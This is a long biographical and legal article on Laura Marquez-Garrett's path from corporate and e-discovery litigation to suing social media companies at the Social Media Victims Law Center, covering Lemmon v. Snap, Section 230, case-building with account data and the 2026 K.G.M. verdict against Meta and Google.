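# Laura Marquez-Garrett: from corporate litigation to suing social media and AI chatbot companies

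## Education and corporate litigation, 1999 to 2021

Laura Marquez-Garrett is a Seattle lawyer who sues social media and AI chatbot companies on behalf of families who blame them for harming their children. They work at the Social Media Victims Law Center (SMVLC), which Matthew Bergman founded in November 2021 to bring such cases. Their suits against Character.AI and OpenAI are among the first in American courts to test whether a chatbot's maker is legally responsible for its design, as a carmaker is. For nearly twenty years before this work, they mostly represented defendants.

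### The legal terms

A civil lawsuit in the United States starts when the injured party, the plaintiff, files a complaint containing unproven allegations about what the defendant did and which laws that broke. Lawyers tend to specialise in representing either plaintiffs or defendants. In injury cases, plaintiffs' lawyers usually represent individuals and take a share of the money they recover, while defence lawyers represent companies or their insurers and generally bill by the hour.

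The defendant usually starts by filing a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case because the claims would fail in law even if every alleged fact were true. If the judge denies the motion, the plaintiff still has to prove the claims, but the case can proceed to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Discovery is especially important in a suit against a technology company because the company holds most of the evidence. After discovery, the judge can decide the case without a trial if the important facts are not genuinely in dispute. Most cases settle before a jury hears them.

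Product liability law holds companies responsible for injuries caused by defective products or by a failure to warn of a product's dangers. A manufacturing defect affects only the units that were made incorrectly, such as a cracked bottle, while a design defect affects every unit. To decide whether a design is defective, courts in some states ask whether the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Others weigh its risks against its benefits and ask whether the company could feasibly have chosen a safer design. This law developed around physical goods, and lawyers still argue over whether an app or a chatbot is a product.

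Section 230 is a 1996 federal law under which online services are generally not liable for what their users post. It largely explains why a lawyer would turn to product liability. A claim that a platform should have taken down a harmful post directly conflicts with Section 230, while a claim that the company built a dangerous feature might avoid it. It is less clear that the law applies to a chatbot's words, because they come from the company's own model rather than another user.

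### Berkeley, Harvard and the first two firms

Marquez-Garrett graduated magna cum laude from the University of California, Berkeley, with a BA in 1999 and earned a law degree from Harvard in 2002. According to their Social Media Victims Law Center biography, they joined the *Harvard Latino Law Review* as an editor in 2000 and were editor-in-chief in 2001 and 2002. They also chaired community outreach for La Alianza, a Latino students' group at the law school.

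Avvo's *Laura Marquez-Garrett*, an entry in an online directory of lawyers, lists the dates of their early jobs. They spent the summer of 2001 at Thelen Reid, a San Francisco firm with several hundred lawyers, and returned as an associate (a salaried junior lawyer) in 2002. From 2006 to 2008 they worked there as a contract attorney, usually a lawyer hired for a term or project who is not in line for partnership. Martindale's *Laura Marquez-Garrett*, another directory entry, dates their admission to the California bar to 2002 and the Washington bar to 2008. They also moved to Foster Pepper, a Seattle firm, in 2008 and stayed until 2011.

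They arrived there as the American mortgage market was collapsing, and they wrote about it for the people who had to deal with the consequences on the lending side. Avvo lists eight articles between 2008 and 2011, six in *Scotsman Guide*, a trade magazine for the mortgage business, and two in *U.S. Banker*. The titles give a fair idea of the readership: *When State Regulators Come Knocking*, *Fighting Back on the Buyback*, *Guess What? Regulation Z Already Changed*. (A buyback is an investor's demand that a lender repurchase a loan it has sold. Regulation Z is the federal rule on what lenders must disclose to borrowers.)

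Marquez-Garrett (2012) gave this advice in an opinion piece, *Out-of-State Customers Bring Increased Risk*, about a problem that internet lending had made common. The borrower lives in one state, the lender is licensed in another, and the borrower's home state wants to regulate the loan. Avvo lists the piece as published in *U.S. Banker* in 2011, and the 2012 date comes from a repost on an anonymous blog. The piece is written entirely for lenders and goes through their defences in the order a litigator would raise them.

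The lender should first ask whether the other state has personal jurisdiction, or legal power, over it. The Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process limits that power, so a state cannot remove the limits by passing a law. Jurisdiction over a company does not automatically extend to its owners or employees, and the defence is stronger if the borrower travelled to the lender's state to get the loan. The lender should then ask whether the statute applies to companies outside the state. Marquez-Garrett gave the example of Washington, whose regulators sometimes relied on the state's Check Cashers and Sellers Act, although many of its provisions seemed to assume a business inside Washington.

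The last legal defence is that the Constitution limits how far one state may regulate commerce between states. Two federal appeals courts had recently ruled on this. In *Quik Payday v. Stork*, the Tenth Circuit let Kansas require a licence from companies that dealt with its residents online, but declined to decide whether Kansas could also regulate things like interest rates. In *Midwest Title Loans v. Mills*, the Seventh Circuit held that Indiana could not apply its law to business that took place wholly outside Indiana. Marquez-Garrett warned readers not to rely heavily on either decision, because both depended on the specific facts of the case. She concluded that fighting a regulator can cost more than settling, even with good defences, so a lender should work out its defences early to strengthen its bargaining position, and keep talking to the regulator.

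This defence advice is the best available evidence that the practice focused on helping lenders resist state consumer protection enforcement or negotiate it down. The jurisdiction arguments also apply outside lending. Anyone who sues a California technology company and its founders in another state can expect the defendants to raise them.

### Lane Powell and electronic discovery

The Seattle Daily Journal of Commerce (2011) reported on 10 August that Lane Powell, another Seattle firm, had hired Marquez-Garrett into its litigation group. It described their practice at Foster Pepper as focused on financial institutions. On 1 January 2014 they became a shareholder, the equivalent of a partner in a law firm that is legally a corporation. By then their work had shifted towards electronic discovery, and the firm's announcement, Seattle Business' *Laura Marquez-Garrett*, lists them as co-chair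 of the Electronic Discovery, Technology and Strategy group. According to MTMP (Mass Torts Made Perfect, a conference for plaintiffs' lawyers), they specialised in this field for roughly the last ten years of their corporate career. Their work at Lane Powell still included finance, as Martindale lists mortgage lending, securities litigation and class action defence among their areas there.

Electronic discovery, or e-discovery, covers email, chat messages, databases, phones and anything else that companies keep in digital form. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, which covers Seattle, warned in its *Guidelines for Use of the Model Agreement Regarding Discovery* (2013) that e-discovery can be "extremely burdensome, time-consuming, and expensive". That expense creates a business opportunity for any law firm that can do the work more cheaply.

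In September 2024, for example, Lane Powell lawyers agreed with their opponents in a dispute between incense businesses on rules for the discovery of electronic records. Marquez-Garrett had left the firm by then. A magistrate judge signed the *Agreement Regarding Discovery of Electronically Stored Information* in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington.

A company that expects a lawsuit must first take reasonable steps to keep relevant evidence, so its lawyers send staff a litigation hold, an instruction to stop deleting. A judge can punish the loss or destruction of evidence, which lawyers call spoliation. The duty to preserve has limits. In the incense case, nobody had to keep server logs, temporary files or deleted data that only forensic tools could reach, unless the other side showed good cause.

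Collection means finding the relevant data and copying it without altering it. Each side had seven days to name its custodians, the people whose email, phones or accounts probably held evidence, along with shared drives and outside services such as cloud storage. Within fourteen days of the order, the two sides had to confer on search terms. Lawyers often fight over these terms, because a document that no search finds will probably never reach the other side. The agreement discourages searching for a company's own name, which returns nearly everything. A party that objected to a term as too broad had to report how many documents that term alone brought up.

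Lawyers then review the search results for relevance and for privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyer and client. Software removes duplicates and keeps only the fullest version of each email chain. On a big case, it can also sort documents by predictive coding, which Lane Powell offered clients as a way to cut costs. Lawyers mark a sample of documents as relevant or not, and a program uses those decisions to sort the rest. A party lists any document it withholds entirely as privileged on a log, so that the other side can challenge the decision.

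Production means handing the documents to the other side. Each document gets a unique number and, if the other side asks for it, comes with its metadata: author, recipients, dates and times, and a hash value. A program computes the hash value, a string of characters, from the file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Spreadsheets and databases are handed over in their original format because an image of a spreadsheet would lose the formulas.

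Forensic investigation goes beyond this routine. An examiner makes an exact copy of the storage in a phone or laptop and uses it to work out what someone did and when, sometimes including what they deleted. This is intrusive, and in the incense case a party that wanted to inspect the other side's machines on site had to show a specific need and good cause, or get agreement. MTMP credits Marquez-Garrett with several successful forensic investigations but does not name them.

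Lane Powell sold all of this as a service. Its team wrote clients' policies on what to keep and for how long, managed outside vendors and negotiated over who would pay. It also worked as special discovery counsel, hired by a client or another law firm for this part of a case alone, and MTMP lists that role among Marquez-Garrett's own. Lane Powell also advertised "offensive electronic discovery strategies", or ways to get data from an opponent. This work carried over most directly to the later cases, where the evidence is the platforms' own data.

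In November 2013 Digital WarRoom (2013), a software company, announced that Lane Powell had adopted its review system, which it promoted as a way for firms to process data in-house and avoid charges by volume. Lane Powell also claims "a leading role" for its team in a revision of the Western District's local rules on e-discovery. Digital WarRoom makes the same claim in nearly the same words, so the two count as one source, and neither names Marquez-Garrett in connection with the revision. There is slightly better evidence of Marquez-Garrett's own standing in the field, as they belonged to Working Group 1 of the Sedona Conference, a body of lawyers and judges whose principles on electronic documents American courts often cite.

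At some point the firm set up a separate discovery division, Lumos. Vault's *Lane Powell*, a profile of the firm for job-seekers with figures from 2020, describes Lumos Discovery as handling everything from document collection to production, with a staff of lawyers, certified specialists and paralegals. Lumos also mapped clients' data so that a company knew what each of its systems held before anyone sued.

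Marquez-Garrett's role in creating the practice group and Lumos is a bit less certain than their later biographies suggest. MTMP's biography, written after the move to SMVLC, credits them with having "founded and led" both. The 2014 announcement lists them as co-chair of the group, and according to a later, undated Lane Powell notice, Jessica Walder joined Marquez-Garrett as co-chair. A founder can share the chair, but the founding claim appears only in the later account. The sources also differ on recruitment. MTMP lists Marquez-Garrett as the firm's hiring partner in 2019, while Lane Powell's notice lists them as joining Julie Engbloom as co-chair of the hiring committee. The biography may slightly overstate the role, or the two posts may belong to different years. From 2020 they also co-chaired a new committee on diversity, equity and inclusion.

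### "Big Law" and the missing clients

SMVLC describes the whole twenty years as a career in "Big Law", an informal term that usually means the largest and best-paying American firms, with many hundreds of lawyers, offices in several major cities and more or less the same salary for every new associate. Thelen Reid fits this description well enough, but Lane Powell fits it only loosely. Vault counts nearly 200 lawyers at Lane Powell, in Seattle, Portland and Anchorage, with no office abroad. Its first-year lawyers in Seattle earned $150,000 when the biggest national firms paid $190,000. Pfeifle (2013), writing for an association of privacy professionals, called the firm "super-regional", which seems about right.

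Vault lists Bank of America, Wells Fargo, Starbucks, Nordstrom and Chevron among the companies that Lane Powell has represented. The term "Big Law" fits the firm if it means working for large corporations, but as a description of the firm's size it is accurate only up to 2008.

The public record does not show which of those companies, if any, Marquez-Garrett defended. Their biographies and directory entries name no clients or cases, and web searches for reported decisions under the name Marquez-Garrett find none from these years. Older decisions may carry the name Laura R. Garrett, which Avvo also lists. The lack of search results is weak evidence about their work, because most commercial disputes settle without a published opinion, and a lawyer who runs discovery may never sign the briefs that lead to one. *Benchmark Litigation*, a guide that ranks trial lawyers, listed Marquez-Garrett as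 a "Future Star" from 2016 to 2021.

SMVLC says Marquez-Garrett gave up a "predominantly defense-oriented practice" in early 2022, and both the lending article and Martindale's entry support that description. One possible exception is their membership in the Seattle Municipal Court's conflict attorney panel, which Avvo lists without dates. Lawyers on such panels defend people who cannot afford a lawyer when the public defender has a conflict of interest.

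## Leaving corporate practice for the Social Media Victims Law Center, 2021 to 2022

In early 2022, Marquez-Garrett joined the Social Media Victims Law Center, which was less than three months old. Its founder, Matthew Bergman, had never litigated an internet case. He had made his career suing companies over asbestos, a cancer-causing mineral once common in insulation and brakes. He planned to use the same approach against apps, treating them as dangerous products whose makers had failed to warn people about them.

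### From asbestos to the Facebook documents

Bergman graduated from Lewis & Clark Law School in Oregon in 1989. In *Prepared Written Testimony of Matthew Bergman*, Bergman (2026) told a Senate committee that he clerked for two federal appeals judges and then joined a large national firm that represented companies facing environmental claims. Like Marquez-Garrett, he started on the corporate side, but he left much sooner. His firm now advertises him as having 30 years of asbestos experience, which seems to be rounded up. In CAMG's *Lawsuits Against Social Media Giants with Matthew Bergman*, an interview with the marketing agency that helped launch the new firm, he said he had been a lawyer for 30 years and had represented injured people for 25 of them.

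He told CAMG that he was no longer satisfied with compensating people for old injuries and was looking for a way to prevent new ones when he heard Frances Haugen testify. Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, had copied thousands of the company's internal documents and leaked them in September 2021. She told Congress that autumn that Facebook consistently put profits ahead of users' safety. Pirate Wires, a technology publication, says the documents appear to show, but do not definitively prove, that the company knew its products were harming teenagers' mental health.

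Bergman compared them to the Sumner Simpson papers, which had exposed the asbestos industry's cover-up of the harm its products caused. The comparison makes legal sense because a product liability case often depends on whether the company could have foreseen the harm, and the company's own research is about the best evidence of that.

Bergman has also named the US Surgeon General's advisory on young people's mental health as a reason for founding the firm, both to Lewis & Clark Law School and in *Making Social Media Safer*, a Children and Screens podcast interview. But the advisory came out on 7 December 2021, three weeks after the firm opened.

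### Lemmon v. Snap

Evidence of what a company knew is of little use if a judge dismisses the case before discovery, as judges usually did under Section 230. The way around Section 230 came from a car crash in Wisconsin in May 2017 that killed three young men, aged 17, 17 and 20. Their car had reached 123 miles an hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them, Landen Brown, had opened Snapchat and used its Speed Filter, which put the user's current speed on a photo or video.

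In 2019, Brown's parents and those of Hunter Morby, another of the three, sued Snap, the company behind the app. They argued that the speed filter was dangerous in combination with Snapchat's trophies and other rewards, which users received without being told how to earn them. The parents alleged that many users suspected a snap taken at 100 miles an hour would earn a reward. They said Snap knew or should have known this from news articles, an online petition, at least three earlier accidents and another lawsuit. Snap had warned users not to use the filter while driving, but the parents said the warnings did not work.

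The trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230. A snap is a user's post, which Snap transmits, and much of the filter's appeal was showing friends the number. Snap argued that the claim therefore depended on what users communicated to each other.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and Washington, reversed that decision on 4 May 2021. Judge Wardlaw (2021), in *Lemmon v. Snap*, applied a test from an earlier case, *Barnes v. Yahoo!*, whose author was the judge who had given Bergman his first legal job. Under *Barnes*, a company has immunity only if it meets all three of these conditions:

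1. It provides or uses an interactive computer service.
2. The claim treats it as a publisher or speaker.
3. The information at issue came from someone else.

Nobody disputed the first condition. On the second, Wardlaw looked at the duty Snap had allegedly broken. Publishers review material and decide whether to run it or take it down. Manufacturers have a different duty, to avoid designs that pose an unreasonable risk of injury. Snap could have met that duty "without altering the content that Snapchat's users generate", for instance by restricting the app at dangerous speeds, which the parents said it had failed to do. Wardlaw held that claims against Snap do not all become claims against a publisher just because publishing users' posts is a cause of nearly everything that happens on Snapchat.

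The third condition also failed. Snap had built the filter and the reward system itself, and the parents said in their complaint that the danger was the speeding and that Brown's snap itself harmed no one.

The ruling revived the case but did little else. The judges did not decide whether the parents had adequately alleged that Snap's design caused the crash, because the trial judge had not addressed that question in his second ruling or settled whether California or Wisconsin law governed it. Wardlaw called Snapchat a product without arguing that it was one. In a footnote that matters a great deal for later cases, she wrote that the parents could not blame Snap for publishing other people's snaps of speeding, even if those snaps had encouraged the boys.

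Eric Goldman, a law professor, found the opinion hard to decipher. In *The Ninth Circuit's Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat's Speed Filter*, Goldman (2021) wrote that it more likely meant Section 230 still applies when a design defect produces third-party content, which he thought would cover most lawsuits. He also expected the parents to lose in the end. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, also read the decision narrowly. If they are right, *Lemmon* helps a plaintiff suing over a speedometer much more than one suing over a feed of other people's videos.

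### The launch and the fee

Bergman and his colleagues based what he called a "very narrow legal theory" on *Lemmon*. He discussed it with Robert Klonoff, a professor at his old law school, and others. He announced the new firm on 15 November 2021, with three clients.

The announcement did not yet match the theory very well. The headline Social Media Victims Law Center first issued promised to hold companies accountable for "the damage cyberbullying causes". Users do the cyberbullying, so a claim about it faces a Section 230 defense. The copy now on the firm's website has the same date but refers to addiction instead, which is easier to attribute to design. The original did already describe a cycle of addictive use. The firm still used the word "cyberbullying" in a press release of 20 January 2022.

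Despite its name, SMVLC is a business. The notes to Center for Humane Technology's *Social Media Victims Lawyer Up with Laura Marquez-Garrett* (2023), a podcast episode, correct the host for calling it a nonprofit, although a list of links on the same page repeats the mistake. The firm works only for a contingent fee, according to Social Media Victims Law Center's *Contact Us for a Free Case Evaluation*. It takes a portion of what the client recovers and charges nothing if the case fails. In a video for prospective clients, the firm warns that it is trying to make new law and cannot guarantee financial success.

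An anonymous source at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told Pirate Wires that Bergman was an "ambulance chaser" running a lawsuit factory disguised as an advocacy group. The fee alone is poor evidence for that, because few families could pay lawyers by the hour to fight Meta. But the firm stands to profit from the claims it publicises.

Bergman says the lawsuits are meant to cost companies money, because that gives them a reason to make safer products. He gave Children and Screens the example of a carmaker that could save $50 million a year by fitting bad brakes. If lawsuits would cost it more than that, it will fit good brakes, however greedy its managers are. He thinks immunity under Section 230 removed this incentive for social media companies.

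### The Rodriguez complaint

Tammy Rodriguez of Enfield, Connecticut, sued Meta and Snap in federal court in San Francisco on 20 January 2022. Her daughter Selena had died by suicide the previous July, aged 11. Social Media Victims Law Center's *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2022) alleges that Selena had struggled for more than two years with an extreme addiction to Instagram and Snapchat. It also alleges that constant notifications kept her from sleeping and that adult men repeatedly solicited her for sexual images. A therapist said she had never seen a patient so addicted to social media. When her mother took away her devices, Selena ran away to get online elsewhere.

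Most of the 23 pages follow the pattern of an ordinary product liability case. Two claims, for defective design and failure to warn, rest on strict liability, which does not require a plaintiff to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A third claim alleges negligence, and a fourth relies on California's law against unfair business practices. According to the complaint, Meta and Snap could also have made their designs safer at low cost, for example by checking users' ages or telling parents when a child was using an app for more than three hours a day or during sleeping hours.

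The complaint borrows heavily from *Lemmon*. It again describes Snapchat's trophies and their secret rules, and compares them to slot machines. A separate section disclaims any attempt to hold the companies liable as publishers, saying they could make their products reasonably safe "without altering, deleting, or modifying the content of a single third-party post". This is very close to Wardlaw's reasoning.

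Some of the allegations are harder to reconcile with her footnote because they involve posts or messages from other users. The complaint alleges that algorithms steered Selena towards harmful content and that the apps let predatory adults reach her. Bergman argues that the companies chose to design their algorithms this way and should be held responsible for that choice, but the court in *Lemmon* did not decide whether he was right.

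The complaint also shows how much the firm depended on Haugen's leak. It states that Meta had "actual knowledge" of the harm. For Snap, which had no equivalent leak, it alleges similar internal research only "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that the plaintiff believes something but cannot yet show it.

Bergman said at the time that this appeared to be the first complaint of its kind against Meta, according to BloombergQuint's *Meta, Snap Sued Over Social Media 'Addicted' Girl's Suicide*. In 2026 he told the Senate that it was the first product liability claim against any social media company over an injured child. *Lemmon* contradicts the broader claim, since Hunter Morby was 17 and his parents sued Snap over its design in 2019. Insurance Journal's *Mother Sues Meta, Snap Over Social Media 'Addicted' Daughter's Suicide* (2022) also noted that earlier suits had blamed social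 media for a young person's suicide.

### Marquez-Garrett's move

The Rodriguez complaint lists Bergman and a San Francisco firm, Andrus Anderson, as the lawyers, but not Marquez-Garrett. This fits Marquez-Garrett's account in *Can't Look Away*, an April 2025 Democracy Now! interview, that Bergman filed the first complaint in January 2022 and they joined in February. MTMP and the Center for Humane Technology also give February, while their SMVLC biography gives January. The dates could both be correct if they left Lane Powell in January and started work in February, but February is better supported as the starting date.

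Marquez-Garrett told Democracy Now! that they might not be doing this work without Haugen, "because we didn't know what was happening". Before taking the job, they had played with Snapchat's photo filters with their own children. According to a leaked document they quoted in the interview, Facebook's algorithm for recommending other users had contributed up to 75% of inappropriate contact between adults and minors. They have also said that they gave up a secure, well-paid post from which they had expected to retire, which makes money an unlikely motive.

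The firm's biography gives a less personal reason for the move, saying that Marquez-Garrett joined to help hold social media companies accountable. MTMP gives the same reason and adds a phrase about protecting "users from foreseeable harm." That phrase also appears in SMVLC's standard description of itself, so it probably came from the firm.

Bergman soon gave Marquez-Garrett a prominent role. In the CAMG interview, recorded within months of the first filings, he told other lawyers with possible cases to email him or "my partner, Laura". The Aspen Ideas Festival later listed them as senior counsel.

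### What a specialist in digital evidence added

Bergman told the Senate that he had been "dragged kicking and screaming into the computer age". He knew how to prove that a product had injured someone, but these cases would need different evidence. In an asbestos case, a lawyer has to show that the client was exposed to a particular company's product, often decades earlier. When a child has used Instagram, much of the evidence of exposure is in the account data.

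Marquez-Garrett told Democracy Now! that they compare a child's platform data with medical and school records, looking for use at night or during lessons that the parents did not know about. "That's where the proof is," they said, but they added that the firm can track only a sliver of the usage. The data can show when a child was online and for how long. It is weaker evidence that the use caused harm, because a child who is already depressed may also stay up all night on a phone. The Ninth Circuit left a version of this question open in *Lemmon*.

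The same records help the firm decide which cases to take. Marquez-Garrett said the firm does not sue Snapchat over a fentanyl poisoning if the child was using drugs before joining the app or went on the app to find them. Marquez-Garrett had done many early case assessments at Lane Powell, which are quick reviews of the evidence to judge how strong a case is. These reviews matter more at the Law Center because it earns nothing when it loses.

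The companies' remaining files would be more valuable than the documents Haugen had disclosed. Bergman told CAMG that hers were probably "the tip of the iceberg", and that the firm had to survive a motion to dismiss before it could demand the rest. Getting them would mean fights over discovery, which Marquez-Garrett had spent a decade handling, mostly for the party that held the documents.

They were also licensed to practise in California, whereas Bergman had needed the court's special permission to appear in the Rodriguez case and a local firm to file it. In July 2022 SMVLC sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and its owner ByteDance in the same court, on behalf of Toney and Brandy Roberts, whose daughter Englyn had died at 14. The first page of the complaint lists Marquez-Garrett as the plaintiffs' attorney, with a California bar number and a San Francisco office address.

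## The social media cases and campaigning, 2022 to 2026

The Roberts case was one of Marquez-Garrett's early complaints against technology companies, which number more than 1,200 by the Social Media Victims Law Center's count. No social media addiction case reached a jury until 2026. For four years, Marquez-Garrett mostly chose clients, collected their records and tried to persuade judges that the apps' design had caused the harm.

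### Building a case

Marquez-Garrett told Democracy Now! in April 2025 that the firm files suit only for children who have had medical treatment or have died. The rule is practical because a treated child usually has a medical record written before anyone thought of suing. The lawyers compare that record with the child's school records and account data.

The account data can show a child's hours of use, what the child asked an app for, and what the app showed them. Marquez-Garrett's usual example is Mason Edens, a boy going through a breakup who, they believe, searched TikTok for inspirational quotes. By their account, TikTok showed him videos about breakups and suicide. In *Social Media Addiction*, a February 2026 Democracy Now! interview, they contrasted this with a search engine, which lists Chinese restaurants when someone searches for them.

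They call the difference a design defect. They say that social media companies program their algorithms to hold attention above all else, and that outrage and distress hold it well. They propose giving users something like a television remote control, including a way to slow the algorithm down. They compared Meta's own safety fixes to putting a fire extinguisher in a Ford Pinto, a 1970s car notorious for fuel-tank fires, without replacing the defective part.

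The firm declines fentanyl cases where drug use came before Snapchat. In those cases, Snap could reply that the child would have found a dealer anyway. Marquez-Garrett also stresses how many of the children had no earlier signs of trouble. Marquez-Garrett said this of Englyn Roberts, but a *60 Minutes* report that Democracy Now! played in the same interview described her writing about struggles with self-worth, relationships and mental health. Her parents had not known, so a clean history may only mean that no adult had noticed a problem.

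Meta generally responds that teen mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). This is a serious objection in any one child's case, because nobody can know how that child would have fared without Instagram. The plaintiffs reply that they don't legally have to prove that. In California they have to show that the company's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, meaning more than a trivial one, even if there were other causes. Evidence of months of hidden night-time use followed by lost sleep and worse marks does not settle whether the app caused the harm, but it is more useful to a jury than a parent's suspicion.

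### Follower lists and like counts

Marquez-Garrett told Democracy Now! about Jordan DeMay, a high school football player who died by suicide after sextortion, which is blackmail with sexual images. A blackmailer on Instagram posed as a young woman, got an explicit photo from him, and threatened to show it to everyone he knew.

That threat is much more frightening if the blackmailer knows the names of a boy's relatives and classmates. They said Instagram makes a user's follower and following lists visible, so a stranger can take screenshots of those names and send them to him. The alleged defect is that the lists are visible, and the alternative design is to hide them for all users, which they say would not affect how the platform works or how people communicate on it. The harm is panic in a teenager who has no time to think. In one of the firm's cases, the blackmail took about 27 minutes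 from start to finish.

This argument is fairly close to *Lemmon v. Snap*, the speed filter case, because Meta built the display and could hide it without changing anyone's posts. Meta can still argue that a criminal made the threat and caused the death. It is also hard to say how much hiding the lists would help. Marquez-Garrett said the numbers "would go down" but gave no estimate, and also said blackmailers sometimes find athletes through high school Instagram pages, which would still be there. Hiding the lists would probably slow blackmailers down more than stop them, but a delay could matter a lot in an encounter that lasts 27 minutes.

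Project Daisy was Meta's test of hiding the number of likes on a post. The alleged defect is the public count, which encourages teenagers to compare themselves with others, and the alternative design is the hidden count that Meta had already built. According to Marquez-Garrett, Meta found that hiding likes would improve teenage girls' mental health and prepared publicity for a launch, then dropped the plan because advertisers and influencers wanted to see the numbers. That account is a bit too simple, because Instagram gave users an option to hide like counts in May 2021, so the dispute is about the default setting.

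Project Daisy is legally useful because a company cannot easily call a design impractical after building and testing it. If Marquez-Garrett is right about the results, the test is also evidence of what Meta knew. The test is weaker evidence of causation, because an average improvement across thousands of girls would not show that like counts made a particular girl ill.

### What the case totals count

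Published totals for this work variously count complaints, families and children. An undated biography from Seton Hall's law school, written no earlier than 2024, credits Marquez-Garrett with more than 600 complaints. An undated Aspen Ideas Festival biography gives more than 1,000 complaints filed and more than 4,000 families represented through the firm. In April 2025, Democracy Now! used the 4,000 figure for the number of children the firm represented. By February 2026 the number of complaints had reached 1,200, according to Democracy Now!'s *Predatory Tech*.

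There are more families than complaints, probably because some clients share a complaint or the firm has not yet filed their cases. The largest total is a joint one for Marquez-Garrett and Bergman. On 7 May 2026, Social Media Victims Law Center's *Laura Marquez-Garrett Featured in WIRED* said that they had "contributed to" more than 1,500 of the more than 3,000 such lawsuits filed in five years.

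Marquez-Garrett has a forearm tattoo with one ray of sun for each child whose death they attribute to social media or an AI product. In February 2026 it had 296 rays. They said these represented only the children whose complaints the firm had drafted and filed or whose parents they had met.

Numbers like these raise the suspicion that lawyers are advertising for clients and filing whatever comes in. *'You may be entitled to compensation'* (Graham, 2026) described a rush of such advertising after the March 2026 verdicts. One website promoted on the radio offers parents a free case evaluation by a "legal specialist", who may not be a lawyer. A marketing firm, The Sentinel Group, runs the site and screens potential clients for attorneys. Elizabeth Tippett, a law professor at the University of Oregon, told Graham that the lawyers are looking for "the person in the haystack" who suffered a very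 serious harm. So the advertising is expected to bring in many weak claims, and the system depends on someone rejecting them.

SMVLC also recruits online, with a form for a free case review beneath its press releases. Marquez-Garrett answers the criticism by pointing to the firm's intake process. The contingent fee also gives the firm a reason to avoid weak cases, but the incentive is smaller in mass litigation, where a company may settle thousands of claims at once and pay for some that it would have beaten individually. Marquez-Garrett did not say how many inquiries the firm rejects, which would be the best evidence of whether it screens out weak cases.

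### Multidistrict litigation and test trials

Handling thousands of similar lawsuits separately would overwhelm the courts. In multidistrict litigation, or MDL, a panel of federal judges sends related cases from around the country to one judge, who handles discovery and other pretrial work for all of them. Each plaintiff keeps a separate case, unlike in a class action. A case that isn't settled or otherwise resolved during this stage normally goes back to its original court for trial.

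The social media MDL, before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Northern California, includes suits by individuals, school districts and state attorneys general. California's state courts have grouped their cases before Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles. A few lawyers lead the joint work on behalf of the others. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) names Joseph VanZandt as co-lead lawyer for the families and other plaintiffs.

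Shared discovery lets lawyers question an important witness once for all the cases. Marquez-Garrett gave the example of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a Meta whistleblower who wrote the memoir *Careless People*. By Marquez-Garrett's summary, one chapter describes Meta offering advertisers a way to reach teenage girls when they felt most insecure. Marquez-Garrett understood that Meta had obtained a temporary order to stop Wynn-Williams from publicising the book, but the MDL court ruled that the plaintiffs' lawyers could question her under oath.

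Discovery does not show what a jury would award, so judges choose a few cases, called bellwethers, for early trial. The verdict binds only the people in that case, but both sides use it to estimate what the rest are worth. Marquez-Garrett has also filed outside the MDL, in state courts including Delaware and New York, and told Democracy Now! that the firm is looking for the points "where we can break through" against some of the best-resourced companies in the world.

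### The K.G.M. verdict

The breakthrough was a case in Kuhl's court brought by K.G.M., a 20-year-old Californian whose first name is Kaley. She said she got hooked on YouTube at six and was using Instagram by nine, and that the apps had fuelled her depression and suicidal thoughts. She also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial.

K.G.M. was an SMVLC client, but Mark Lanier, a well-known trial lawyer, and Rachel Lanier represented her in court. Marquez-Garrett attended the trial and explained it to the press. Bloomberg Government's *Verdict Shows Risk Facing Social Media Firms* (2026) includes a photograph of Marquez-Garrett outside the courthouse with victims' families on the day of the verdict. The verdict is a success for their firm and for the legal theory they had worked on for four years, but news reports credit the Laniers with winning the trial.

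During the trial, Marquez-Garrett said its significance was "not about a verdict" but about making documents and testimony public. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, both testified. Mosseri called Kaley's use problematic but denied that the app was "clinically addictive". Frances Haugen, who supports the plaintiffs, partly agreed with him about the word. She told Democracy Now! that this kind of dependence is not medically classified as addiction and that the scientific term is compulsive use, though she thought Meta was using the distinction to play down the harm.

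The jury heard seven weeks of testimony and deliberated for nine days. On 25 March 2026 it found both companies negligent. It also found that the platforms were a "substantial factor" in Kaley's depression and suicidal thoughts, according to The Lanier Law Firm's *Jury Hits Meta and YouTube with $3 Million Compensatory Verdict*. The damages came in two parts, which Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial* sets out:

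| | Meta | Google | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Punitive damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Total | $4.2 million | $1.8 million | $6 million |

The jury awarded punitive damages after finding malice, oppression and fraud. "We wanted them to feel it," one juror told reporters. For either company, $6 million is a small sum, but thousands of similar awards would be a significant expense.

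Both companies asked Kuhl to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* reports that they relied mainly on Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of a publisher's right to carry lawful speech. These arguments have some merit. An endless feed without content would not hook anyone, so a claim about the feed may really be a claim about the videos.

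Kuhl rejected the arguments on 9 June. She wrote that the jury had repeatedly been instructed not to consider content, and that there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design features harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content found on that platform", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). She held that the evidence was sufficient to support the jury's finding on causation. She also found that Meta had never adequately warned of the harms to minors, according to Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal.

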